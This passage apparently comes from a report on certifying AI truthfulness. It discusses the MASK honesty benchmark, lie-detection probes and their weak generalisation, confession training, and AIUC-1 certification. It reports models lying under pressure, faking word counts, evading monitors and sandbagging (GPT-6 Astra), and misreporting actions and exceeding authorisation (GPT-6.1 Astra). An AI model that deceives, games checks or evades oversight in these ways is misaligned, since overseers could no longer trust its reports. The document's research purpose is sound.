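Evans and colleagues considered a standard that required only honesty but decided against it, partly because they doubted that anyone could identify the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one whose beliefs nobody could identify. Training could also unintentionally produce such a system, because a system that can lie undetected may earn higher rewards.

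A certifier could respond by accepting only designs whose honesty it knows how to check. Evans and colleagues thought this approach was promising, but they expected it to need a lot of oversight and to rule out many designs, which might mean that few developers take part.

An honesty standard would also miss a falsehood that one part of a product passes on in good faith, as the company spokesperson does in their example. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built most of the product could be held responsible for the falsehood if the product as a whole could clearly have avoided it.

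An honesty standard could encourage false beliefs. If training rewards a system for both selling hats and being honest, the system can satisfy both goals by believing that the hats block all ultraviolet light. A developer could deliberately arrange for it to hold this belief only when talking to customers, so that it still orders the right stock. The system would then be honest while telling every customer something false.

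The standard against negligent falsehoods avoids these problems because it does not depend on what the system believes. Evans and colleagues still wanted certifiers to test honesty as one part of a truthfulness standard, and researchers have since developed several ways to test it.

### Catching a model contradicting itself

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid the debate about what a machine's beliefs are by defining a belief as whatever a model answers consistently when it is not under pressure to lie. Their benchmark has 1,500 test cases. They published 1,000 and held back the rest to detect models that had adapted to the public ones.

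In a hypothetical example, a certifier tests a system on whether UVA can damage skin, a simple question with a known answer (it can). The certifier first pressures the system by telling it that it is a sales assistant, that the shop's hats let UVA through and that its job depends on sales. When a customer asks whether UVA is harmful, the system answers that only UVB damages skin.

The certifier then asks the system three times, in separate conversations without the sales role, whether UVA can damage skin. It also asks two related questions, such as whether dermatologists recommend protection against UVA. The system answers yes every time, so the certifier records that the system believes UVA can damage skin.

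A language model classifies each reply as "can", "can't" or "no clear answer", and ordinary software compares the results. Here the statement contradicts the belief, so the test records a lie. It would instead have recorded an evasion if the sales answer had been vague, or a lack of belief in the system if the neutral answers had disagreed with one another.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, which include asking a model to invent statistics or to continue a draft containing falsehoods. Another kind tests whether a model that has already stated a falsehood doubles down. This test is close to the demand never to lie to cover up a mistake, which Evans and colleagues thought a system might be able to meet.

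Few models would have met it in 2025. Of ten leading models that Ren and colleagues list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27 per cent. None of the models they show gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of cases. Evasions made up much of the rest. The benchmark's honesty score is 100 per cent minus the share of lies, so a system that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

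Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). They concluded that honesty depends more on design choices and later training than on scale. This may be out of date, since a blog post, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, notes that few newer models have reported results. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that larger models generally lied less in the researchers' tests, but with exceptions. The larger of two open models from OpenAI lied in 42 per cent of cases and the smaller in 26 per cent. A certifier can't infer a model's honesty from its size or accuracy, so it would have to test each model.

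One weakness of MASK as a basis for certificates is that its automated verdicts are imprecise. When people marked 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time. That is good enough to tell a model that lies in 27 per cent of cases from one that lies in 63 per cent, but much too imprecise to check that a model lies in at most 1 per cent.

The other weakness is that a system can pass by lying consistently. If the developer has trained the hat seller to deny in every conversation that UVA is harmful, its neutral answers will match its sales talk. MASK also records whether beliefs are correct, so the certifier would see that something was wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. MASK would do better with a system that believes the falsehood only while selling, because its neutral answers would contradict its sales talk.

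### Looking for lies inside the model

Even if a model lies consistently, its internal computations might reveal the lies. As a neural network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect the activations for statements labelled as honest or as lies, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe then gives each new statement a suspicion score.

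In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four open models. The researchers had evidence that the models were lying because the models, when instructed to, gave wrong answers to questions they otherwise answered correctly. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes that saw only the text of a reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing.

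With every layer and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99, but the average fell to 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie. On questions where models gave wrong answers to users with harmful intentions, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More training data often worsened results on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes were learning signs of one particular set-up.

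Other comparisons ran into the same problem. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise some kinds of lies and tested them on the rest. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. The researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing also gives 0.5 on this measure.

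| Detector | Measure | Familiar or instructed lies | New or trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's layers (Goyal and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Model fine-tuned to recognise lies (Hopkins and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the statement itself (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
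| Pattern of replies to 50 unrelated questions (Cooney and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A certifier would care most about the last column, since it can't know in advance what kind of lie a developer's training has produced.

Cooney and colleagues also had another AI model read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. This worked much better on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favoured this method, because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning.

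Asking a model whether its own statements are true can detect lies as well as a probe can. Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.82 this way across five settings. A copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to be honest reached 0.88, and probes did worse than either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that already censored certain information, rather than models made dishonest for the experiment. Asking the censored model about its own response again worked well, and probes were an alternative that needed less compute. But Wang and colleagues note that their models had learned to lie without learning to defend the lies when asked to judge them. If a developer trained a system to do both, this method would be much less useful.

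### Whether the model was lying at all

These results depend on labels that mark which statements were lies, and the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or may produce the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Earlier findings about lie detectors, both favorable and unfavorable, are therefore hard to interpret.

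To get better evidence, they checked whether some of their own models used the hidden belief elsewhere. One model had learned to treat its user as a woman and deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it chose the feminine verb form, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On new questions of this kind, the models acted on the trained belief in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the version. The experiment is similar to what Evans and colleagues had suggested, which was to ascribe to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour.

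The method is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose by other means, which excludes the best-hidden lies.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In a MASK scenario that Hopkins and colleagues describe, a model acting as a drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on packaging, although its instructions mention possible contamination. The model may be lying or only playing a character who would say this. When a second AI model reviewed their labels with more information, about a quarter changed. A customer who asks about the recall is misinformed in either case, which is a good argument for judging the statement rather than the belief.

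### Training models to confess

A developer can also train a system to report its own failings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that writes a second output after its main answer, a confession that reports how well it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to cheating on a test raises the model's reward.

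The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to write sentences of particular lengths. It didn't count the words, but added numbers such as "(12)" to make it look as if it had. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the probability that the model broke a rule and then failed to confess at 4.4 per cent. The wording suggests a share of all test cases, which would make the figure less impressive than it looks. The model would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke a rule in half the cases, and 44 per cent if it broke one in a tenth of them. A certifier would need to know what share of violations went unconfessed and how often the model confessed to things it hadn't done. Wang and colleagues had a model that admitted its wrong mathematics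 solutions 77 per cent of the time but also said its correct ones were wrong 40 per cent of the time.

According to The Decoder, confessions became more accurate during training even as the main answers got better at fooling a weak automated grader. That is encouraging, but the training did not penalize the model for confessing. If a company could lose its certificate over a confession, it would have a reason to train the system to confess less.

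Training against a lie detector carries a similar risk. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that such training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. It produced honesty under certain conditions, such as when the detector caught most lies and the model was strongly penalised for drifting far from its original version. A certifier would do well to keep its detector away from developers, since passing the test is weak evidence of honesty if the system was trained against that detector.

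### What a certifier would need

Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies are reluctant to give because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate. Based on their results, a certifier could reasonably ask for only the layer nearest the output, since 100 labelled replies with that layer gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.92) than 3,000 without it (0.90). Even this may be hard to get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

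The certifier would also need a written definition of belief, or the developer could dispute every finding. MASK's definition is usable because two certifiers could apply it and compare results, though it covers only what a system outputs when it is not under pressure.

The hardest requirement to meet may be a low enough rate of false alarms. Apollo Research had reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73 per cent of lies. When lies are rare, false alarms outnumber the lies caught, as with software that marks answers as true or false. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, about 93 per cent of the replies flagged by the corrected probe would be honest.

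A certifier that checks for falsehoods can have people look up the facts and discard false alarms. This doesn't work for honesty, because nobody can look up what a system believed. If people checked whether each flagged statement was true, the certifier would be testing truthfulness, and the probe would only help it choose which statements to check.

### Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026

Reading a model's written reasoning held up best in the comparison by Cooney and colleagues, but it became less reliable on a leading model a few months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection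 and sometimes get past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning.

OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor did. If those flags depended partly on reading Astra's reasoning, some of the improvement could come from that reasoning revealing less to monitors. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond written reasoning.

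According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some safety researchers were more worried that Astra's design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, would encourage competitors to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Such a standard would help an honesty certifier more than a slightly better probe would, because it would preserve access to the certifier's best source of evidence, the model's readable reasoning.

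On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

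OpenAI held back a flagship model partly because of how the model reported on its own work, which suggests that such tests can be good enough to act on. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, and the press accounts give neither a failure rate nor a threshold. It is also unclear whether the deception alone would have stopped the release. An outside certifier would have to publish its threshold beforehand.

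This kind of deception is also the easiest to check. If an agent reports that it ran a set of tests, a certifier can look in the logs to see whether it did, without knowing what the agent believed. A false report might still be a mistake, but users would have the same reason to object to it.

### Claims a certifier could sign

A certifier could already sign a statement such as "under the listed kinds of pressure, this system contradicted its own neutral answers in 4 per cent of cases and evaded the question in 20 per cent". People would have to check the automated verdicts, and the certificate would have to name the system's version and the kinds of pressure. A certifier could also certify how often an agent's reports of its actions match the logs, if the certifier controls the logs or can verify them. Or it could attest to how a company trained the system, for example that the company rewarded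 honest confessions and kept certain lie detectors out of training. This is close to the check on good development practice that Evans and colleagues suggested.

A certifier could not certify that a system says what it believes. Cooney and colleagues describe the kind of claim a safety case would need, such as 95 per cent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal, and conclude that present detectors can't support such claims. A certifier also couldn't fairly withdraw a certificate on the basis of a high suspicion score from a probe, but it could treat the score as a reason to investigate. If the suspicious statement turned out to be a negligent falsehood, the certifier could penalise the company without proving that the system had lied.

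## 2025 and 2026: the first certificates that require hallucination testing

The closest thing to a truthfulness certificate that a company can buy is certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answer questions. To stay certified, a company must have outsiders test its system for hallucinations at least every three months.

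The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote the standard and launched it in 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company came out of stealth that July with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC wants to combine a standard, audits and insurance in one business.

The research organisation MITRE, the law firm Orrick and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helped to develop AIUC-1. So did more than 250 company security chiefs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard. Their influence may be one reason why the standard focuses far more on security and data protection than on accuracy.

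### The requirements about hallucination

The whole standard, as of 15 July 2026, is attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It has 51 requirements, some of them optional, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Three of the 51 are specifically about hallucination:

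| Requirement | What the company must do | Examples AIUC gives |
|---|---|---|
| D001 | Have safeguards against hallucinated outputs | Checking facts, flagging uncertain answers, requiring citations |
| D002 | Appoint expert third parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months | Recording the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope, the results and the fixes |
| E003 | Write a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money | Telling customers, freezing the system, correcting it |

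D001 and E003 govern what the company does, much as a management-system standard would, and only D002 requires measuring the system's answers. According to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of the D002 entry on the outside website myctrl.tools, D002 is mandatory and applies to systems that generate text or speech.

The maker of the hat-selling system could meet D001 by having the system quote the manufacturer's data sheet and cite the page. AIUC's list of evidence includes a safeguard of this kind called "groundedness", which usually means that the source documents support the answer. But if the data sheet wrongly claims that the hats block all ultraviolet light, the system can give customers a grounded answer that is false.

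The other two reliability requirements concern tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software. The company has to stop unauthorised calls and have outsiders test for them. It should also log tool calls, which would reveal when an agent falsely claims to have sent a refund. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to rely on such records and to treat an agent's account of its own reasoning as unverified.

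Two of the safety requirements are also relevant. C010 requires quarterly outside testing for harmful outputs, including deception, angry replies and offensive content. The hat seller's exaggerations could therefore count against it twice, though the requirement doesn't define deception. C011 requires the same testing for answers outside the system's intended scope, such as political discussion and health advice. A sales agent that refuses to discuss politics has fewer chances to make false claims about it.

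### How a company gets the certificate

Suppose the company that makes the hat seller applies. It first chooses an auditor and agrees on which product to certify. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The applicant therefore decides what counts as one and which one to submit. The company could submit the careful version it built for a department store and leave out the pushier one it sells to discount websites.

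AIUC then looks for gaps between the company's practices and the requirements. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, says AIUC's team also helps the applicant close those gaps, including by updating policies and making technical changes. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids firms that certify AI management systems from giving this kind of help, but the rule doesn't apply to AIUC-1.

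AIUC then runs the technical tests itself. They cover hallucinations, leaks of private data, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the agent reads. Before the final audit, the company seeking certification can fix any problems the tests uncover. This is good for customers, but AIUC would need new questions to find out whether a fix had worked.

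The auditor reviews the documents and, according to Sensiba, the system's code, settings and logs. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that the auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Estimates for the whole process range from four to ten weeks.

The certificate is valid for 12 months if the system has technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes a customer-service agent. Between tests, the company decides for itself whether a change needs formal approval. AIUC's examples of changes that need it include choosing a new model and anything that moves the system's evaluation results by 10 per cent either way.

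### What a pass means

D002 sets no maximum hallucination rate and no minimum number of test cases. The copy on myctrl.tools adds only that the test report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and deadlines for fixing problems. Under that wording, a company could get a bad result and still comply if it had a plan to improve. AIUC may apply a threshold when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but buyers can't find one in D002. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended that banks record their "acceptance criteria" for tests of high-risk AI systems. D002 would be much stronger if it included such criteria.

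The applicant also influences what the testers look for. Under requirement C001, it lists its own risks and grades their severity according to its "risk tolerance", and D002 requires the testers to base their scope on that list. One company could therefore class a wrong claim about sun protection as severe while another classes it as minor. Hospitals would have a similar problem comparing the "severe" and "critical" hallucination rates that Pieces advertised.

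The number of test cases is vague too. Schellman (2026) mentions thousands of adversarial scenarios and Sensiba thousands of adversarial prompts, but both totals cover all the risks together. If 500 of them concerned hallucinations and the system got every one right, that would show only that its error rate on such questions was below roughly 0.6 per cent. Because the questions are adversarial, the tests are also closer to the search for the worst falsehoods that Evans and colleagues described than to their measurement of typical conversations.

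In practice, the "expert third parties" who judge the answers are AIUC, which is independent of the applicant but not of the scheme. D002 does not specify whether people or software mark the answers, or how often the marking may be wrong.

The results go into an audit report, which the company receives along with the certificate and a badge for its website. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report, because the badge doesn't show which product AIUC tested, how it performed or which version of the standard applied. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results. A large company buying software can demand these documents, but an individual shopper can't and sees only the badge.

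The public has been able to look up certificates since June 2026, when the Cloud Security Alliance began letting companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its online registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This makes false claims of certification easier to expose, though the alliance is not neutral, since it helped develop the standard.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that certificates should inform institutions' judgment without replacing it. A buyer can reasonably conclude from an AIUC certificate that somebody outside the vendor has recently looked for hallucinations in a particular product, and that the vendor has a plan for dealing with them. That is more than a buyer can conclude from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it doesn't include how often the product is wrong.

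### Who has been certified

Several companies have an AIUC-1 certificate. Schellman audited UiPath, which sells automation software. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May. Recraft, an image-generation company, has also announced one, but it may not have involved a hallucination test because D002 applies to text and speech. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* has an AIUC-1 entry for Alpharun, which makes AI tools for coaching sales staff.

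Fieldguide's case is a little circular because its agents are certified and its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits. One certified AI product could therefore help auditors assess others. If it missed a kind of error in its own work, it might miss the same kind in the other products' work.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is the best-known case because of its insurance. In BriefGlance's *AI Gets a Safety Net*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that insurers offer special cover to companies that earn the certificate and that ElevenLabs was the first to prove this approach works.

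Intercom, the company behind Fin, appears among AIUC's early supporters. Fin's guide explains the scheme in detail but does not say that Fin is certified, though people sometimes assume it is.

### One company in most of the roles

With an appliance such as a hair dryer, separate organisations do much of the work. AIUC does most of it for AIUC-1:

| Job | Hair dryer | AI agent under AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
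| Write the standard | ULSE | AIUC, with advisers |
| Test the product | A laboratory | AIUC |
| Examine the company's records | The certifier, where needed | An outside auditor |
| Issue the certificate | UL Solutions | AIUC |
| Approve those who do the checking | ANSI National Accreditation Board | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance for those who pass | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, with insurers |

ULSE and UL Solutions are sister organisations, so the separation in the middle column is imperfect. But an outside body checks the certifier's competence, and nobody does that for AIUC.

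Using the word "accredited" for AIUC-1 auditors obscures this difference. When Schellman became AIUC's first auditor in February 2026, its announcement used "accredited" in the headline and "authorized" in the text. Both words mean that AIUC had approved it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited Schellman, but for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The other auditors' authority to audit against AIUC-1 also comes from AIUC. Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among them, and describes its own accreditation as provisional until it finishes a "witness audit", a first audit under observation.

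Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the scheme's most serious problem, and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argued that the roles create a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains when more companies get certified, because certificates lead to more tests and more insurance, but a strict hallucination test would turn some customers away.

Zeltser sees the credit-rating industry as the closest precedent. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds (the "issuer-pays" model), which gives the agencies a reason to be generous and helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors of AI agents face similar pressure, since applicants choose their auditor and can pick a lenient one the next year. AIUC's concentration of roles helps a little, because AIUC always runs the hallucination test itself and applicants can't shop around for another tester.

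### Whether insurance keeps the tester honest

AIUC's founders reply that leniency would hurt AIUC itself, because it would bear the losses on certified agents. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host invested in the company, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that nobody buys the insurance if the requirements are too strict or have little to do with real risks, and that insurers pay for the accidents if the requirements are too lax. Kvist gives two historical examples, the insurer-funded laboratory that became UL and Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which was founded in Philadelphia in 1752, developed rules for safer building and inspected houses.

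This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, since nobody expected them to compensate investors for a bad rating. How much better depends on who pays the claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and that AIUC works with existing insurers. If those insurers pay most of the claims and AIUC mainly earns fees, a run of bad certificates would damage AIUC's reputation and future business, but the insurers would bear the immediate loss. Investors bore the losses on badly rated bonds in 2008, and that didn't make the ratings honest, because few investors checked them.

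Insurers may do more checking than those investors did. Dattani explains that insurers have almost no history of AI losses to set prices from, and that AIUC can offer them its test results as a substitute. An insurer that receives the failure counts can charge more to a company with more failures. The premium would then work like a rating and carry more information about hallucinations than the certificate, although only the insurer and the company would see it.

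Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would care much more about some falsehoods than others. TBPN Digest describes the ElevenLabs policy as covering financial losses from hallucinations, as well as data leaks. A falsehood costs the insurer money only if somebody notices it, traces a loss to it and makes a claim. Franklin's company would hear about a burned house, but a customer who buys the wrong hat because the agent exaggerated may never find out. A policy can make this worse by rewarding a company for errors that are hard to notice. Insurance therefore gives AIUC and its partners a good reason to look for invented refund policies and wrong prices, but much less reason to look for profitable lies, which Evans and colleagues feared most.

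However, an insurance policy makes the insurer something like an adjudicator. When a customer claims that an agent's false statement cost it money, the insurer has to decide whether the statement was a hallucination and whether it caused the loss. If insurers published those decisions, they could become a useful record of what agents get wrong.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* shares the concern about developers choosing their own auditors. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessments they make. AIUC-1 partly follows this approach. Companies that pass can get insurance, but the scheme still depends on tests and audits that the applicant requests.

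AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest. It has also warned, in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, that relying on a few testers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". A scheme in which one company runs every hallucination test is a clear example. AIUC could reduce the danger without changing D002, which already lets any qualified third party do the testing. Having independent laboratories run the tests and publishing the lowest result AIUC would accept would answer most of Zeltser's objection.

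### Other outside tests for false output

A test of an insurance company's chatbot in Singapore shows what a certifier could measure. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that Verify AI, a separate testing firm, examined a public chatbot that a multinational insurer had designed to encourage better driving. The firm measured the chatbot's basic accuracy with questions that a language model generated from the documents the chatbot was supposed to rely on. Other questions tested whether its answers were consistent and whether it refused questions it should have answered. The firm also used a statistical method to support the evaluation with formal proofs of correctness.

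That is closer than D002 to the procedure a truthfulness certifier would need, because it specifies a source for the right answers and accounts for refusals. Like a groundedness check, though, it can't catch an error in the company's own documents. It also produced a report on one chatbot, not a certificate other companies could apply for.

Insurers outside the AIUC scheme seem to depend more on paperwork. *AI Insurance Readiness Evidence Package*, by the consultancy EPC Group, lists Munich Re with Mosaic, Armilla, Counterpart and Testudo as sellers of AI-specific insurance, and says insurers in this market accept only customers with documented evidence of how they govern AI. It also reports that Beazley and QBE, which sell cyber insurance, have begun to cap AI losses at around 10 per cent of a policy's limit. A consultancy's account is weak evidence of what insurers do in private, but if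 it is right, a company could get AI-specific insurance by showing how it manages its chatbot, without anyone measuring how often the chatbot gives false answers.

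## 2023 to 2026: what a certificate would cover

AIUC-1 covers a single AI agent, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a whole company manages AI. A truthfulness scheme would also have to choose what to certify, and that choice would determine what customers can conclude from a certificate and how quickly it goes out of date.

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The pharmacy rents a language model from a supplier, which runs the model on its own computers. The pharmacy adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. It also connects the model to a database of drug interactions and a list of each branch's stock. Customers use the chatbot in the pharmacy's app.

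### Five things to certify

The certifier could test only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The result would help the pharmacy choose a supplier, but its customers would learn very little from it. The pharmacy could instruct a truthful model to recommend its own brand of painkiller for everything, or make a mediocre model much more reliable by connecting it to a good database.

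Testing the model together with its prompt and tools avoids this problem, but the database changes every week as regulators publish warnings, and a certificate that lapsed with each new entry would be useless. The certifier could let the contents change but require their source and the way the model looks them up to stay the same.

A certificate for the finished product would also cover the rest of the app. This matters if, for instance, the app cuts off a warning about alcohol when it shortens a long answer, or the chatbot answers from memory when the database is offline. AIUC-1 is closest to this kind of certificate. According to Sensiba, its audits include a review of the system's architecture.

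Any of these certificates could be limited to one domain of use, such as interactions between medicines that adults buy without a prescription. The chatbot would then have to recognise a question about a child's dose as outside the domain and decline it. This certificate would also go out of date when a new medicine went on sale.

A certificate for the pharmacy's processes could remain valid even if the pharmacy replaced the model entirely. That is convenient for the pharmacy, but it shows that the certificate provides little information about the answers.

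| Certified object | What a customer could infer | What should void the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model did well without the pharmacy's additions | Any retraining or compression of the model |
| Model with prompt and tools | This combination rarely stated falsehoods in tests | A new model, an edited prompt or a different tool |
| Finished product | The app's answers were rarely false when the certifier tested it | Any of the above, or a change to how the app handles answers |
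| One domain of use | Answers on this subject were rarely false | New medicines or guidance, or a shift in what people ask |
| Company processes | Somebody is responsible for errors | A failed audit, or abandoning the procedures |

A certificate would be most useful to customers if it covered the product in a named domain, since that is what they use. The certifier would also have to record the exact model, prompt and tools, or nobody could tell whether the product had changed.

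### Same name, different behaviour

Prompts alone can make a chatbot less truthful. Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, had three incidents of this kind in 2025. In February its instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May an altered prompt made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In July it produced antisemitic posts after an update to its instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

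The February change shows how narrow such a fault can be. A certifier could have put 3,000 general questions to Grok without asking one about Musk and misinformation. If a pharmacy instructed its chatbot to play down one drug's side effects, a certifier could miss that just as easily.

Suppliers can also retrain a model and keep its name. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch. On 25 April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and had finished for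 free users by the next day. Sycophancy can lead to falsehood, as when a pharmacy chatbot confirms a customer's mistaken belief about her medicine.

A fault in the supplier's computers can have a similar effect without anyone intending a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

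### How often rented models change

In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers reach hosted models. Each time, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations larger than usual. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

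If changes happen at random at that rate, a model has a 58 per cent chance of changing during a 12-month certificate and a 19 per cent chance during a quarter. Using a different method, a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Most were cheap endpoints, which may be less stable. One of the eight changes had a public explanation, which was that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one model from the French company Mistral to an entirely different Mistral model.

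Asking the supplier may not help. When the researchers contacted four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

Renting a fixed version seems to help, at least with some suppliers. The 2025 study detected no changes in 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, including a dated version of GPT-4o, but detected one in GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. The pharmacy's contract should therefore name the version and require notice of any change to it or to the software that runs it. Neither study measured whether the changed models were more or less truthful, so a detected change isn't evidence of a fault, but it is a reason to test again.

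### Proving which system is answering

In 2021 Evans and colleagues linked the problem of confirming that a company is running the certified system to remote attestation, the computer security term for proving to someone elsewhere what software a computer is running. As far as they knew, a general solution required trusting some part of the remote hardware or software. One possibility they gave was to run the system on the computers of a trusted third party, which could check the code.

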